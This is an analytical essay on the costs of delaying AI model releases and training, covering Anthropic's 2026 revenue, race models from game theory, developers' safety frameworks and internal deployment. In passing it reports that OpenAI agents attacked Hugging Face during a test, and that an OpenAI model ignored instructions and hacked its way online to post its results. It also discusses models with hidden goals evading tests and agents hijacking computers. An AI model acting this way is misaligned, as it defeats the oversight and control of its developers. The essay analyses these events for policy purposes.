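Google took more than two and a half years from Bard's release to recover, and it could afford to. Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, and its search advertising revenue grew from $162 billion that year to $198 billion in 2024, while its chatbot was behind. Google could also offer Gemini to the billions of people who already used its other products. But Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, according to the prospectus quoted by Hürriyet Daily News. If it fell two years behind, it would have to pay for its recovery from savings or investors' money.

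Google also fell behind when the market was small. In 2023 few businesses had built a chatbot into their work, so Google mostly had to win over people who had not yet chosen one. A developer that fell equally far behind in 2027 would have to persuade companies to replace systems they already depend on.

### Anthropic's spring and summer of 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown largely on customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, problems with how Fable retained data, and OpenAI's impressive Astra. If he is right, customers were comparing models and moving some of their spending elsewhere, even though Anthropic kept releasing new ones.

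Astra can't explain much of the slowdown, because it reached its first customers on 3 September, with less than four weeks of the quarter left. Other causes probably contributed. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. In August Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its rules and who, by its own estimate, had provided 5–7% of its revenue that year. Losing them halfway through the quarter would have cost it roughly half a billion dollars. Axios also reports that the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release, which would have reduced sales further if the suspension lasted into July.

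Anthropic's revenue growth slowed less in dollars than in percentage terms. The growth rates imply that its quarterly revenue rose by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and about $5 billion in the third. The Indian Express reports that each of Anthropic's five largest customers spent more in the third quarter than in any previous quarter. So customers who could have left within days mostly stayed and increased their spending, though more slowly than in the spring.

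The second quarter is more useful for judging a release delay. Anthropic kept Mythos, its best model, on restricted release until June, and its revenue still grew by 145%. Customers kept buying its other models, presumably because no rival was selling one that was clearly better, though growth might have been higher with Mythos on general sale. The same delay in September, when Astra was arriving and prices were falling, could have cost Anthropic much more.

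A developer can't know how much a delay will cost when it decides to wait, because the cost depends largely on what its rivals release in the meantime. According to Scripps News, Amodei has described Anthropic's delays in launching models as "costly", but he did not give a figure.

### When waiting costs less

If a developer's computers are already running at capacity, a new model won't let it process more text. Delaying the model then costs only the extra revenue it would have earned over the old one on the same machines. This may apply to Anthropic, whose prospectus lists a shortage of computing power among its major risks, according to Muppidi and Hirsch.

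However, the limit is partly a choice. By Grandhi's figures, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers. Much of the rest supported research and training. In principle, Anthropic could switch some of those machines to serving customers whenever demand justified it, and delaying training might free some of them.

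Customers may also prefer a model that works reliably to one that arrives early. The programmer behind Tech Trenches went back to Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks of trying Opus 4.6 because the newer model had stopped following instructions. He then avoided the newest version for most of the following year. His experience fits Mowshowitz's list of unpopular models. A developer that uses a delay to fix such faults might keep customers it would have lost by releasing on time. The gain is smaller if the delay goes to work customers never see, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.

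Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that responsible behaviour will attract business. He writes that when new employees tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He claims only that something similar happens "sometimes" with customers. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that his examples include turning away companies controlled from China. Anthropic loses the revenue from sales it refuses whether or not other customers admire the decision, and there are no public figures on how many customers pay more for a careful supplier.

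Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, so investors did not seem to expect a large loss from the postponed training run. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is also weak evidence about release delays, since this was a training delay.

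The market's rapid growth also gives a late developer a chance to recover. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told AFP that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. If growth continues at that pace, a developer that loses 10% of its customers' spending during a three-month delay can still compete for most of what customers will spend the following year, provided its model is good enough when released.

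## Why a developer that waits alone expects to lose

What a developer loses by delaying depends heavily on its rivals, so executives often say they would slow down if everyone else did. This argument comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although they would both be better off if neither went ahead.

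### A table for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that needs three more months of safety work. Together they will make $10 billion in sales over the next year. If they release at the same time, now or later, they split this equally. If only one releases now, it takes $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each early release also adds a risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. That risk costs each developer an expected $1.5 billion, whichever of them released early.

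| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A $5 billion, B $5 billion | A $0.5 billion, B $6.5 billion |
| **A releases now** | A $6.5 billion, B $0.5 billion | A $2 billion, B $2 billion |

If B waits, A earns $6.5 billion by releasing and $5 billion by waiting. If B releases, A earns $2 billion by releasing and $0.5 billion by waiting. A therefore releases either way, and so does B. Each earns $2 billion, but would have earned $5 billion if both had waited.

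This happens because releasing early moves $3 billion of sales to A but adds only $1.5 billion to A's own accident costs. The other $1.5 billion falls on B, so A ignores it. Both developers would wait without any agreement if being first moved only $1 billion of sales, or if each early release cost the developer responsible more than $3 billion in expected damage.

The table also assumes that the developers choose once, at the same time, and can't make binding promises. Real developers release models several times a year. If B can see that A has broken a truce and can retaliate by rushing its next release, A has less reason to break it.

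*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, instead assumes that only the first developer to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, can cause the disaster. If B is going to build one anyway, A hardly changes the danger by joining in, so A might as well try to win. But if B waits, A would create the danger by building one, so A prefers to wait whenever the probability of disaster is higher than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. This threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

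Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes: both developers build or both wait. Neither developer would want to break an agreement to wait if it was sure the other was keeping it. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more.

That argument works better for people than for companies. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so a disaster may not be nine times as bad for a company as winning is good. The calculation is uncertain even for an executive. One reader commented that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think winning is worth an enormous risk. The first table is probably closer to an ordinary release decision, in which each developer's model adds its own risk and the main temptation to release is sales.

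### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal account of how a race erodes safety. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the "enmity" between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

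When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would win 1 time in n anyway, and lower safety makes those wins more dangerous, a loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

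Adding teams lowers safety. A team bears the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win as the number of teams, n, grows, so those consequences count for less in its decisions. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2, where teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
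|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more information raises the risk of disaster. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits its safety level, s, which equals the lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Extra teams reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

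The link between lead and safety matches Amodei's view that a short lead leaves little time for caution. But the model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how much a six-week delay would hurt a developer. It covers a single decisive race in which teams sell nothing along the way and can't watch their rivals and respond. It also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. A developer whose own AI model caused an accident might suffer much more than its rivals, through lawsuits and lost customers, and would then have more reason to be careful.

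### When even the winner expects a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms with limited resources competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

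Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of earning the firm that builds it $100 billion and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion. The winner expects a net loss of $50 billion, while every other firm expects to lose $100 billion. Each firm would therefore rather win the race than lose it, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

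The fear of being overtaken could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that slows everyone would remove that fear.

But the model also gives some support to acting alone. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The commitment isn't credible, though, if the firm can quietly restart training the next week.

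Economists disagree about whether the number of firms matters. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier found the opposite effect in a different model, where players push a risky activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none may survive. In this model, extra players make everyone less reckless, and the main danger comes from having at least two players. Going from five frontier developers to four might therefore help or hurt, depending on how the danger arises.

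Gan (2026) tries to estimate the harm from competition between AI developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper covers the period between an AI that can automate the programming side of AI research and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that three racing developers would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power each could use for research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down by less, and the industry would get much less of the benefit.

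These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to race at that speed. A more robust result is that cutting research delays progress less than one might expect, because computing capacity keeps growing. Halving the share of computing spent on research extends the 18 months to only about 22.

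### What a lead is worth and who can see it

These models mostly concern a single final prize, but the AI market has not worked that way so far. Google recovered from a very late start, and customers divide their work between suppliers. Being second can also have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can push firms to deploy too early when being first is an advantage, but can also make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

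A lead of a few weeks matters more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this speedup began around the summer of 2026. Suppose two developers are six weeks apart, and the leader gets a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six weeks, the leader does work that would have taken 12 weeks before. Then the follower reaches the same model and speeds up too. The gap in capability has grown, but the follower is still six weeks behind. So the lead decides the race only if the leader can use its better model to do something the follower can't undo six weeks later, such as signing customers to multi-year contracts or hiring away the follower's best researchers.

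Developers can't know whether a moment like that is coming. A company that believes there is a 10% chance of one may still refuse to give up six weeks, because it could lose the whole prize. The fear of falling behind can also affect behaviour directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game designed to test this, and reports that falling behind led players to develop less safely. If developers behave the same way, the greatest danger may come from the second or third company in the race, so a pause by the leader could help by letting those companies catch up.

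Waiting is easier if a developer can check that its rivals are waiting too, but delays to training are hard to check. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how much being able to check matters. They model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the best AI system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

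When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms could settle into either racing or a slower pace. When the danger is high, only the slower pace is stable. In the slower equilibrium, a firm with a lead may stop out of self-interest and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. But if firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A longer gap between training and release makes it harder to keep both firms at the slower pace.

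Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, while Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency. They differ mostly because of timing. If a team chooses only once, news of a close rival can only push it to take more risk, but a firm that can keep adjusting can use the news to match its rival's restraint or punish its cheating. Frontier developers adjust constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. However, firms in that model can't speed up safety research by spending more on it, whereas real developers can.

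*The Suicide Region* (2025), which treats the race as an investment decision, casts more doubt on shared danger as a deterrent. It concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. Imposing that liability is the same remedy as raising the accident cost above $3 billion in the first table. A disaster that hurts everyone equally gives each developer less reason to hold back than a fine or lawsuit against the developer responsible.

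### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written this reasoning into their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

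The clause is narrower than critics of AI companies sometimes suggest, because it applies only after a rival releases a dangerous system, not when one is rumoured to be in training. But the condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one with slightly better safeguards may add little extra danger, even if OpenAI would have considered it unacceptable a month earlier. Two or three developers reasoning this way could each loosen their safeguards a little and together end up with much weaker ones.

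The same policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a much stricter rule for several capabilities at the Critical level, including hacking and AI research. It requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, but even this rule did not lead to a long wait.

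Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. In June the company said that other leading developers would also have to pause, in a way that could be verified, for it to change its mind.

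In a stag hunt, a company's promise to wait if its rivals wait is the assurance both sides need. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise commits the company to nothing, because each side expects the other to go ahead and the condition is never met. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a company thinks it is in. One clue is whether it helps create ways to verify that companies are waiting, since a company relying on the condition never being met would have little reason to do so.

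### Proposals to pace the frontier

Amodei took up verification in a September 2026 essay that called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models, so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

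He had not supported a similar proposal in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it well. He did not want to halt training altogether. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access like that of an employee, so they can check whether the company follows its own rules and report incidents.
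2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step are legally difficult and would need government support. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

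The evaluators would reduce the secrecy that, in the models, makes a slower pace hard to sustain. They would also make it harder for a developer to announce a pause and carry on training. But Anthropic took on only the least demanding part on its own. Letting METR into the building is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several weeks of research, and Anthropic left the limits on speed for a step that needs everyone to take part.

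In a related open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI. More than 1,300 of them had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Even if they had the tools to slow down, governments and companies would still have to decide to use them.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was supportive. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The race would then continue inside the companies, where rivals could see even less of it. Six companies,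 including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September, but Gan points out that it provides for controls and audits and sets no limit on speed.

### The critics' reply

Many critics think the race is a convenient excuse, because a company that wants to build the best model, sell it and attract investors would behave in much the same way even if it didn't fear its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a developer can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed, because its own speed influences theirs.

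The blogger thezvi applies this to Anthropic. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices can succeed commercially and pushes others to copy them. Thezvi replies that by building ever more capable models, Anthropic also pushes others to build them faster, and that a company could set a good example from second place. This is a serious problem for Anthropic, although a developer far behind the frontier would have fewer customers and less influence over what others consider normal.

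Some also suspect that AI leaders have commercial motives for supporting a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's essay was marketing before Anthropic's share sale, though he chooses to take its worries at face value. Others fear that rules to slow AI would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and xAI had raised $20 billion while their leaders supported slowing down.

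A company can have selfish reasons for making an argument that is also true. In the first table, both developers want a rule that makes them wait because it would raise their profits from $2 billion to $5 billion, so the table can't show whether a developer that asks for such a rule cares about safety. But a developer that says its rivals keep it from waiting should at least be willing to wait when it has little to lose by waiting, for example when it has a comfortable lead or its rivals have already stopped.

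Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining passes part of this test. It shows that a leading developer can delay its next model for at least six weeks without a promise from anyone else, which the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma would rule out. The decision is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Kaplan's reason for dropping the pause pledge, because Anthropic stopped one kind of training while its competitors could continue.

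But Anthropic may have sacrificed little, since it might not have been ready to begin much earlier. Better security also makes it harder for a rival to steal the next model, a benefit the table leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a company with a lead can pause for its own benefit. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, or if safety required waiting six months.

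### Whether rivals followed

The theories differ on how much rivals slow down when one developer pauses, and Gan warns that if the prize were different, rivals might not slow down at all. OpenAI's forecasters had expected that delaying GPT-4 longer would ease the race, but OpenAI did not test this.

While OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 and Anthropic held back the first Claude, others released comparable models, which made waiting less useful. There is no evidence that either delay led the others to speed up, and they seem to have simply carried on as before.

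Three of the main developers, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, held something back within about four months in the second half of 2026, but this is less promising than it looks. OpenAI was responding to its own agents' behaviour, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a general slowdown. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, several weeks after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not treat a rival's setback as a reason to stop selling.

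Developers seem to have become more cautious in response to accidents than in response to each other's pauses. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and he cited the attack, not OpenAI's August pause, to justify slower progress at Anthropic. The clearest case of one developer copying another is Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, made soon after Amodei's, but that promise did not require OpenAI to delay anything.

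## How far internal use makes up for a release held back

A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. The company can therefore give up sales without necessarily falling behind in research. Delaying training doesn't offer this benefit, because there is no new model to use.

### Research speed

Internal use has so far helped mostly with programming. Scientific American reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because experiments still need time on a computing cluster and someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

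METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) is a better guide, because METR measured the models themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. People still directed the work, and METR cautioned that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

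A developer gains less than this from an unreleased model, because its staff could use the released ones anyway. The gain is only the new model's improvement over those, and nobody has published a reliable measure of it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

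Using a model internally also takes time to improve its successor. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi quotes the technical report in which Anthropic credited the advances behind Mythos to human researchers who had little help from earlier models. He adds that any effect of using Mythos would appear only after another few months. Research done with a model during a six-week delay may therefore not improve a product until long after the delay ends.

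### Keeping a model away from rivals

Rivals can learn from a model as soon as they can use it. In distillation, a company sends another developer's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In 2023, Stanford University researchers paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions in a similar way. Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, but it does require access to the model, so rivals can't distil one that only its developer's employees use.

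Rivals can also use a released model to write their own research code. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes blog post that mostly favours early release, says these two effects together are plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model, because they speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's lead. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. Amodei has also called for measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express.

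It is unclear how much of a lead a developer keeps by withholding a model. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in 2026 at eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Distillation may help open-weight developers stay so close, but there is no public estimate of how much.

Withholding a model also delays copying rather than preventing it. Suppose a rival needs two months after a model's release to copy it. If the developer holds the model back for four months, the copy also arrives four months later, and customers still wait only two months after release for a cheaper substitute. The developer gains time for its own research, but it can't sell the model without competition for any longer than before.

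Secrecy protects methods as well. Anthropic removed from the public version of its report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A developer can keep its training methods secret after a release, but rivals can then measure what those methods achieved.

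### What internal use cannot replace

Employees don't pay for the model, so internal use doesn't replace the revenue lost to a late release. They are also poor substitutes for customers as testers, because most of them work on software or AI and know what the model is supposed to do. Anthropic's staff could try Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 before release, yet many customers disliked all three. A restricted release brings in some outside opinions, but AI Futures Notes argues that it misses most of the benefits of a full one, including broad public understanding of what the model can do.

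A developer can build a reputation without releasing its model. In September 2026, for example, five days after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest open questions in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Outsiders could judge the mathematics without using the model. But rivals also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. Anthropic wanted to avoid sending that kind of signal when it kept the first Claude off the market.

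Visible results probably help with hiring too, as Amodei believes Anthropic's responsible practices do. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models can't easily tell who has them if nobody mentions them. Published proofs may be enough to attract a mathematician, but an engineer who wants to build products people use would presumably want to see a release.

Some developers can replace the revenue lost by holding back a model more easily than others. Anthropic can pay for its research and other internal computing from sales of its older models while it holds back a new one, but only until customers start to leave. Alphabet could cover the same computing costs, about $13 billion a year at the early 2026 rate, with less than a quarter of its 2022 profit. Meta can draw on its advertising business, and xAI on SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses.

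Google still can't ignore a rival's release. People who ask a chatbot a question may not type it into a search engine, so a rival's better chatbot could eventually reduce the advertising revenue that pays for Google's research. But Google has more time than Anthropic before a late release affects its ability to train the next model.

Internal use also needs far less computing power than general release. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power probably helped persuade Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. When computing power is scarce, keeping a very large model for internal use for a few months may be the most profitable option, whether or not there is a safety reason to delay release.

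### The gap between internal and public models

In Apollo Research's report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) warned that economic and strategic incentives might rapidly increase the number of AI systems used only inside the companies that develop them. They also acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal use. More dates of internal use have since become public.

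| Model | Finished training or in internal use | Outside the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | General release in March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | General release in June 2024 | 2–5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | General release of a related model in June | 3–4 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of May 2026 | By early May | Unreleased on 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
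| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of September 2026 | By 8 September | Apparently unreleased on 24 November | At least 11 weeks |

METR called the first of three unreleased Anthropic models "Model 2". Anthropic finished training one of the other two in August or September and the last in September or October. Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos. If Model 2 was one of them, it stayed inside the company for three to four months before release, about as long as Mythos did.

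The gap in months has therefore not clearly grown. It is longer than the shortest estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but shorter than the gap for GPT-4 and far shorter than the one for Google's LaMDA. The comparison is rough because some dates mark the end of training and others the first known internal use. Three of the six gaps are also minimums, so the comparison could change in a few months.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported a score of 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, while the best public model in its comparison scored 57.7%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Mythos led by only 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic chose and ran most of these comparisons itself, but if they are right, its employees had a large advantage in programming, which matters most for building the next model, and almost none in answering science questions.

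Faster research also widens the gap in capability, even when the gap in months stays the same. At METR's estimated pace, four months of internal progress now equal nearly eight months at the earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that unreleased models make the acceleration much easier to see. Adding their scores raised Anthropic's estimated pace from 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and METR warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement.

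Employees can also get more out of a model than customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that developers configure internal versions differently and give them more access to company systems. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. If he is roughly right, employees would keep some advantage even if developers released every model on the day they finished training it.

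By November, the best internal models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Presenting a proof doesn't mean other mathematicians have accepted it, and impressive results in mathematics don't show how much faster the model makes AI research.

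### Moving the risk inside

A release delay protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does little about the model's own behaviour inside the company. AI Futures Notes argues that a delay can even do harm if internal use continues. A model with hidden goals could help build its successor and pass those goals on. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the successor may be capable enough to appear safe when it isn't. The post therefore tentatively recommends delaying a release only if the developer also slows training and internal use, though it accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term.

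Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models could pass flaws on to later ones in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

OpenAI's mathematics model of May 2026 caused a safety problem even though it never went on sale. OpenAI told it to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The company then withdrew employees' access to the model, improved its safeguards and restored access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that one employee welcomed the decision and admitted that it came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI was willing to lose research time over a safety problem, but it didn't tell the public about the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened,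 two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical work.

When a model is used only internally, its developer can stay silent about problems that customers might have made public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that internal use produces no such public signals. The state laws that mention internal use require little of developers, so outsiders mostly learn what a developer chooses to tell them or what journalists find out.

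The Mythos delay is harder to criticise on these grounds. AI Futures Notes saw little risk of a global catastrophe, so it would have preferred Anthropic to release the model soon after training. But Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking by outsiders, and Amodei says the wait gave many companies time to prepare, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Selected companies could also use the model during the last two of the four months, so it was not a complete secret. The objection is stronger against a model that nobody outside the developer knows about and that does much of the work on its successor.

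Some people at the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's summary of an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports a compromise that would give businesses and scientists limited access without releasing the models' full capabilities to the public.

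### Waiting before research use

To reduce this risk, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for capabilities research. The wait gives people time to study the new model before it influences the next one. Safety and security work is exempt once Anthropic has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

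His proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models with a large gain in capability, and regulators could extend it. A developer would lose less research time than the full wait, because staff keep working with the previous model. They would lose a fifth of the waiting period if the new model lets them do in four weeks what used to take five, and half if it doubles their speed. The sales column below spreads the earlier estimate for Anthropic, $1.3 billion to $4.0 billion for a three-month release delay, evenly over the days.

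| Length | Research time lost if the new model makes staff 25% faster | If it makes them twice as fast | Sales lost if general release slips by the same time instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | $0.2–0.6 billion |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | $0.9–2.6 billion |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | $1.3–4.0 billion |

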